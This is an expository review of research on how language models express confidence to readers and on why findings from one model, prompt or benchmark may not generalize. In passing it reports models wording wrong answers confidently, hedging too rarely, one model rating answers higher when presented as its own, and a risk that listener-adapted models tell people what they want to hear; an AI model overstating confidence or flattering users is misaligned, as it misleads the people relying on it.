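A model's confidence can be accurate without being conveyed to the reader. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) studied this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. People read a question with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The questions were multiple-choice or short trivia, and the answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, models released between 2022 and 2024.

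The researchers compared the readers' estimates with the models' internal confidence, which they calculated from token probabilities. They call the difference in average level the calibration gap. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well the readers and the models could tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers overestimated the models' accuracy when they saw the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made readers more confident, although the answers were no more accurate.

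In further experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and whether they expressed low, medium or high confidence. Both gaps narrowed when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. This suggests that the model contained some information about likely mistakes that its ordinary explanations left out.

The remedy depended on researchers who could see the token probabilities and control the wording. A chatbot would have to produce suitable wording itself. A smaller calibration gap also brings readers' confidence closer to the model's, so they would share any overconfidence in the token probabilities. The readers only estimated whether answers were right, so the study doesn't show whether they would have checked the doubtful ones.

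### First-person hedges

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied how people use uncertain answers in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*. In a preregistered experiment, 404 people answered medical questions, some without AI help and others with responses from a fictional search engine based on a language model. Some responses expressed no uncertainty, some used first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but…", and others used impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but…".

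First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure", lowered people's confidence in the system and made them agree with its answers less often, and their own answers became more accurate. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers traced the improvement to people accepting fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear", had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant. This doesn't establish that first-person hedges work better, because a significant effect and a nonsignificant one may differ only by chance.

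The experiment shows how people respond to hedges that researchers wrote and placed. In real use, the benefit depends on which answers the model hedges. Suppose a chatbot gets 80 of 100 answers right and hedges 20 of the 100, and a user accepts 90% of the unhedged answers and 60% of the hedged ones.

| Where the 20 hedges fall | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges at all | 72 | 18 |
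| On the 20 wrong answers | 72 | 12 |
| At random | 67.2 | 16.8 |

Hedging the wrong answers prevents six mistakes without leading the user to reject any right answers, whereas random hedging prevents about one mistake and leads the user to reject about five right answers. Released models have often hedged too rarely to offer much protection. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites a March 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review* in which ChatGPT had to identify news articles from short extracts. It was wrong 67% of the time, hedged 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. Even if every hedged response was wrong, almost 90% of the wrong answers had no hedge.

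The experiment by Kim and colleagues also can't show how people's trust changes over months of use. Someone who sees many hedges on right answers may learn to ignore them. But research on human speakers, which Ulmer and colleagues review, suggests that hedging can help preserve trust. It finds that confident people are persuasive at first but lose more credibility than people who hedge if they turn out to be wrong.

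### Fitting the expression to the listener

The same hedge can mean different things to different people. In studies that Ulmer and colleagues cite, people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Context changes the meaning too. People took "possible" to mean a higher probability when it referred to deafness than to insomnia, even though the two conditions were equally common. Even if a model used "possible" only for answers with a 42% chance of being right, many readers would misjudge that chance.

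Numbers avoid some of this ambiguity but create other problems. People often treat 65% as a rough figure and 52% as a precise one, so a model that states 52% may seem more precise than it is. Some people also find percentages hard to interpret. Speakers tend to prefer to express uncertainty in words, while listeners tend to prefer numbers. In medicine, where misunderstandings can be serious, speakers lean towards numbers too.

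Ulmer and colleagues conclude that models should imitate some of the ways people communicate uncertainty and adapt them to the listener and the situation. Most of the 53 papers they surveyed, all published since 2022, expressed uncertainty only in numbers. They also analysed five commercial models and found calibration errors of up to 44%. The relationship between the models' strengthening or weakening phrases and correctness ranged from a perfect match to the reverse, with more confident wording on the wrong answers.

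Ulmer and colleagues' case for adapting to the listener is convincing on the question of meaning, but adaptation has risks. People hedge to be polite or to avoid blame as well as to express doubt, and a model that copied those habits would make its hedges less informative. A model that adapts to a listener could also start telling people what they want to hear, a danger the researchers discuss. They measured models' language rather than readers' decisions, so their results don't show whether adapted wording would help people catch more mistakes. A direct test would give readers the same answers with the same underlying confidence, vary only how the model expressed that confidence, and record which answers readers chose to check.

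## Why a result on one model, prompt or test may not carry over

Most of the experiments described so far tested a few models on particular sets of questions, using prompts the researchers chose. Whether their results are enough evidence depends on the claim. "GPT-3 can learn to state calibrated confidence" needs much less evidence than "language models state calibrated confidence", but it is easy to treat evidence for the first as evidence for the second.

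### Can, usually and in general

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| A model can do something under some prompt | One prompt that beats guessing on new questions | Failure under many different, sensible prompts, though this never settles the matter |
| A model usually does it | A high success rate across the wordings people really use, over repeated runs | Frequent failures under ordinary wordings |
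| Language models in general do it | The same result in several unrelated model families | A family of comparable models that lacks it |

A model can succeed on every wording in a small test and still fail on a sizable share of other wordings. If it fails on a share f of all wordings, the chance that it succeeds on 20 chosen at random is (1 − f)²⁰, which is still 5% when f is about 14%. The same problem arises when generalizing from a few models to all models. If only half of all model families had some ability, three families picked at random would all have it one time in eight.

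*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) includes coping with reworded requests in its definition of reliability for agents, which are models that carry out tasks for a user. An agent that responds properly to "cancel my subscription" should also respond properly to "end my plan".

### The cranberry juice dispute

In August 2020, Gary Marcus, then head of Robust.AI, and Ernest Davis published examples of GPT-3's common-sense failures in *MIT Technology Review*, under the title *GPT-3, Bloviator*. OpenAI had not given them access to the model, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran a fairly small number of prompts for them. In one story, you absent-mindedly pour a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell anything because you have a cold, and drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, GPT-3's continuation had a lawyer with stained suit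 trousers go to court in a bathing suit.

Gwern Branwen, who wrote the early confidence-rating prompt, replied that a better prompt often brings success. Branwen was still impressed after a week of trying out the model, according to the web page *GPT 3*. Marcus and Davis had expected this kind of reply, and their article includes a prompt that works. The prompt says that some mixtures are dangerous and others are fine, tells the same story, and offers "dangerous" and "safe" as options. GPT-3 chose "safe". Marcus and Davis objected that nobody can know in advance which wordings will give the right answer.

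Both sides had a point, because Branwen was defending a claim about what GPT-3 can do, and Marcus and Davis were disputing whether anyone could rely on it. Marcus and Davis also concluded that GPT-3 has no sense of how words relate to the world, but the failed prompt doesn't show that. GPT-3 was built to continue text, and a story about someone who can't smell a drink and swallows it anyway sounds like the start of a poisoning. Marcus and Davis themselves suggest that "You are now dead" often follows such sentences. Even a model with the information that grape juice is harmless might have continued the story in the same way.

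The successful prompt is weak evidence too, because a guess between two options is right half the time. If someone tries five wordings and the model guesses each time, there is a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) that at least one wording will produce the right answer.

Searching for a good prompt can also inflate the score on a whole test. Suppose ten prompts all have a true accuracy of 70%, and a researcher tries each on 100 questions. The standard error of each score is 4.6 points, so if the errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 77% on average. Testing the best prompt on new questions would remove this inflation. Selection can also make a model look worse than it is. Marcus and Davis printed only some of the prompts they had tried, though they linked to the full list.

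### The order of the examples

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) measured how much GPT-3's accuracy depended on the solved examples in its prompt. In one test, a version with 2.7 billion parameters saw four solved examples and then labelled short remarks such as "Subpar acting" as positive or negative. Its accuracy ranged from 54.3%, barely above chance, to 93.4%, close to the best systems of the time, depending only on the order of the examples. Adding more examples did not necessarily reduce this variation, which could remain large in bigger versions of GPT-3.

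The model tended to repeat answers that appeared often in the prompt or near the end of it. When the prompt gave three positive examples and then a negative one, the model labelled nearly 90% of the test items negative. It also preferred words that are common in ordinary text. On a task with 14 equally common topics, it answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

These habits mostly shifted all the answers in one direction. With one prompt, the model labelled too many remarks positive when the cut-off was a probability of 50%, but raising the cut-off to 68% would have given 94% accuracy. The model could therefore separate positive from negative remarks, even though its answers under that prompt were often wrong.

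Zhao and colleagues corrected the shift by putting "N/A" in place of the test item and measuring which answer the model preferred when there was nothing to judge. They then divided each answer's probability by that baseline:

adjusted score of an answer = P(answer | item) / P(answer | "N/A")

With one prompt, the model gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. An item that it rated 60% positive would then score 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 for positive and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05 for negative, so its label would change to negative. The method resembles the correction that Holtzman and colleagues used for answer options. It raised average accuracy by up to 30 points and reduced the differences between prompts. (The "calibration" in the paper's title refers to this adjustment, and has nothing to do with matching confidence to accuracy.)

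### Thirty-two ways to ask

Changes that look even more trivial can affect accuracy. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the formatting of prompts with solved examples, such as spacing, capital letters and the marks between parts. Accuracy differed by up to 76 points in Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. Differences persisted with larger models, more examples and instruction training. How well a format worked on one model was only weakly related to how well it worked on another, so comparing models with a single format may favour one by accident.

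*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study of 20 models on 39 tasks in which paraphrasing the prompts changed both the models' scores and their ranking.

In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) tested these effects in 15 open models with up to 7 billion parameters, using 2,365 school science questions from ARC-Easy. Each model answered under 32 prompts, which combined four wordings of the instructions, four orders of the options, and either no solved examples or two. The table gives the average accuracy and the gap in accuracy between the best and worst prompts.

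| Model | Parameters | Average accuracy | Range over 32 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 61.0% | 26 points |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 61.3% | 8 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 88.6% | 4 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | 78.1% | 52 points |
| Falcon3-7B | 7 billion | 94.5% | 1.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 96.2% | 1.1 points |

The two smallest models in the table have almost the same average accuracy, but one model's accuracy varies about three times as much with the prompt as the other's. Within the Qwen2.5 family, this variation shrinks quickly as the models grow. Llama-3.2-3B is an exception to the pattern. It averaged 88.5% without examples and 67.7% with two, and fell to 36.6% under one wording when the options were in their original order. Accuracy fell because Li and Ni had put the examples in the same message as the question. When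 they gave the same two examples as earlier turns of the conversation, accuracy returned to about 89%.

Adding examples to a prompt can change which model scores higher. Li and Ni found that Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points without examples but trailed it by 16.6 points with two examples. Averaging the two settings hides this reversal, showing only a 6.4-point lead for Qwen2-1.5B. Such reversals were uncommon. Across four benchmarks, including HellaSwag, 221 of 270 pairs of models had the same clear winner in both settings, and 16 had opposite winners. Llama-3.2-3B was in 15 of those 16 pairs. After finishing the analysis, Li and Ni wrote four new wordings for ARC-Easy, and only one of the 93 clear winners on that test changed.

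### How much comes from the scoring

Some of this sensitivity comes from how researchers mark the answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. When they scored Google's Gemma 2 by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, its accuracy on a harder set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. When they had another model judge whether Gemma's written replies matched the right answers, accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point across templates. This change in scoring also made the rankings of the four open models more consistent, raising the average correlation between pairs of templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

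This is good evidence that the most extreme figures overstate how much a prompt changes what a model can answer. For example, Li and Ni compared the probabilities of option letters, so their results may exaggerate the effect a person would notice when chatting with the same models.

But Hua and colleagues go too far in suggesting that prompts hardly affect whether an answer is correct. They also had people mark the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark. For 27% of these questions, the reply was right under some of the 12 templates and wrong under others. On the hardest science set, the share was 48%. The models always chose the most probable token, so random sampling can't explain the changes.

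Average accuracy can therefore stay the same while many individual answers change, which matters to someone who asks a question only once. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) found this in four models that interpret images of tissue samples. Paraphrasing the questions had no detectable effect on accuracy, but it changed 8% to 23% of the answers.

### What is known about leading models

The evidence on recent leading models is mixed. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from American law school admission tests under three prompts. One simply asked for the answer, one told the model to act as an expert instructor and follow a set method, and one allowed only a one-letter reply. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8%, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8% and 98.0%. Statistical tests showed that each model's scores were equivalent across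 the three prompts to within two points. No prompt noticeably lowered the scores, though they were too close to the maximum for any prompt to raise them much.

A strong model can still fail badly under one prompt. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) had GPT-5.4 judge whether each of 154 contract clauses contained a promise not to sue. With the benchmark's standard prompt, which includes solved examples, it scored 53.9% and answered "yes" almost every time. Without the examples, it scored 92.9%. Two Claude models scored 96% and 97% with the examples, so the prompt was usable. The three researchers work for a company that develops a competing system, but testing without the examples made GPT-5.4 look better. The failure closely resembles GPT-3's one-sided answers in 2021.

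The best prompt for one leading model may be a poor one for another. In *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026), which tests models on electricity network calculations, one change of format raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error by 73% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 13%.

*AlienBench* (2026) tests newer models by having them imagine a creature from another planet. Responses are scored on how novel the creature is, so there is no right answer. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 4.26 under the original wording and between 3.80 and 6.57 under five rewordings that used different words for "imagine", "creature" and "planet". GPT-6 Astra averaged 3.07 under the original wording and between 2.13 and 5.07 under the rewordings. Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than GPT-6 Astra under the original wording but lower under two of the rewordings. Each rewording's average comes from only ten responses,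 so chance may explain part of the difference.

None of these four tests measures stated confidence or everyday common sense. However, there is direct evidence that a prompt's wording affects stated confidence in a fairly recent model. GPT-5.2 rated an answer 8 to 22 points higher when the prompt presented the answer as the model's own.

### Models that change or disappear

A result can also become impossible to check. OpenAI shut down the original GPT-3 models in January 2024, including the one that Lin and colleagues fine-tuned. Google never released the parameters of the largest PaLM, so outsiders could not keep a copy. Researchers can still repeat the experiments on other models, but if the results differ, they can't easily tell whether the original finding was wrong or the change of model caused the difference.

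Models can change while keeping the same name. The blog post *is open ai cooking the books on gpt 3* (March 2022) describes repeating old questions to GPT-3, which had earlier invented explanations for meaningless correlations involving Donald Trump's tweets. The model now gave the same sensible reply each time, that there was no known reason for the correlation. Outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had retrained the model or corrected particular answers.

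Simpson and colleagues saw a similar change in 2026. In March they gave Claude Opus 4.6 rules with nested exceptions, of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". It failed seven of 68 scenarios. They reran each failed scenario ten times and got 70 wrong answers. This is strong evidence that the model could not solve those scenarios under that prompt, since 70 failures in a row make a success rate above about 4% unlikely (0.958⁷⁰ ≈ 0.05). In April, under the same model name, the error rate on the whole set had fallen from 10% to 1.5%. Chance can't explain the drop, but a change to the model or to a default setting could. A reader who relied on the March result would have underestimated the model in April.

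Models with downloadable parameters avoid this problem if researchers record exactly which version they used. Li and Ni didn't record the version, and they offer their saved answers as the thing to reproduce instead.

Results from GPT-3 and PaLM, which were trained only to predict the next token, may not carry over to the models people mostly use now, which have instruction training and are often reasoning models. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) observes that later models depend less on carefully chosen examples but can still be sensitive to phrasing, the requested output format and the tools available. How much a model is set to reason can also change a result. In Ku's tests, switching off reasoning lowered accuracy by up to 8 points, far more than any of the three prompts did for the same models.

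### A standard for general claims

A claim about language models in general should rest on tests of several model families, ideally from different companies. Testing three sizes of one family shows how the result changes with size, but the three models share much of their training text and methods.

Researchers should also use several prompts and fix them before seeing any results. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models make decisions, shows how to avoid picking favourable wordings. One model rewrote each of 285 prompts once, and two others checked that the meaning was unchanged. The researchers kept the 262 rewrites that passed, without looking at how the tested models answered them. They conclude that their result holds for these rewrites, but note that other wordings might have an effect.

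The size of an effect can change with the wording of a prompt even when its direction stays the same. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) reports a preregistered test in which asking for multiple approaches made every tested model reason more, under all four wordings of the request. A short wording tripled the amount of reasoning, while a long one multiplied it by 6.7.

The test questions should be ones that the models could not have trained on and that the researchers did not use to choose the prompt. Each question also needs to be run more than once, because sampling can change the answer even when the prompt stays the same.

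Finally, the error margins should cover the choice of prompts as well as the choice of questions. If s is the standard deviation of a model's scores across m prompts, the 95% margin for its average over similar prompts is about

t × s / √m

where t is 2.78 for five prompts. Suppose a model scores 70%, 74%, 78%, 82% and 86% under five prompts. Its average is 78%, s is 6.3 points, and the margin is about 8 points either way. Adding thousands of questions would barely reduce it, because the uncertainty comes from the wording.

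In *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 graded 234 items under five prompts. The model's agreement with human graders ranged from 0.64 to 0.79, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers call the model stable because the error margins overlap, but overlap doesn't prove stability. The model graded the same items each time, so they should have calculated a margin for the difference between prompts, which could be much narrower.

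### Two early claims

Few papers from 2022 meet this standard, and it would be unfair to expect them to, but applying it helps show what they established. The table covers the claim by Lin and colleagues that GPT-3 can learn to state calibrated confidence, and the claim by Wei and colleagues that writing out the reasoning improves performance on common-sense tests.

| Requirement | Stated confidence | Common sense |
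|---|---|---|
| Several model families | GPT-3 only | PaLM, LaMDA and GPT-3 |
| Several prompts | Confidence as numbers and as words | Reasoning by several writers for LaMDA, one order of examples for PaLM |
| New questions | Yes, generated by a program and of kinds absent from training | Existing public tests |
| Repeated runs | One answer per question | Five example orders for LaMDA, one for the others |
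| Error margins | None in the main results | No spread across example orders for PaLM |

Lin and colleagues mostly state their result as something that "a GPT-3 model can learn", and their evidence supports that kind of claim. It is doubtful that the model was usually well calibrated, because its percentages had a smaller calibration error than a constant guess on only one of the two test sets. The experiment provides no evidence about other models.

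Repeating this arithmetic test today would require harder questions, because a current leading model would probably get nearly all of these right and could be reasonably well calibrated by always stating 100%.

Wei and colleagues argue that ordinary prompts give only a lower bound on what a model can do. Their results support this well. Having the models write out their reasoning raised the scores of PaLM, GPT-3 and LaMDA on the sports sentences by about 13 to 26 points, with no change to the models themselves. For this task, the evidence comes fairly close to supporting a general claim about the very large models of the time, although two of the three were Google's.

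The broader claim that written reasoning helps with common-sense questions carries over less well from one model to another. Written reasoning helped PaLM on all five common-sense tests, but it didn't help GPT-3 on StrategyQA or CommonsenseQA.
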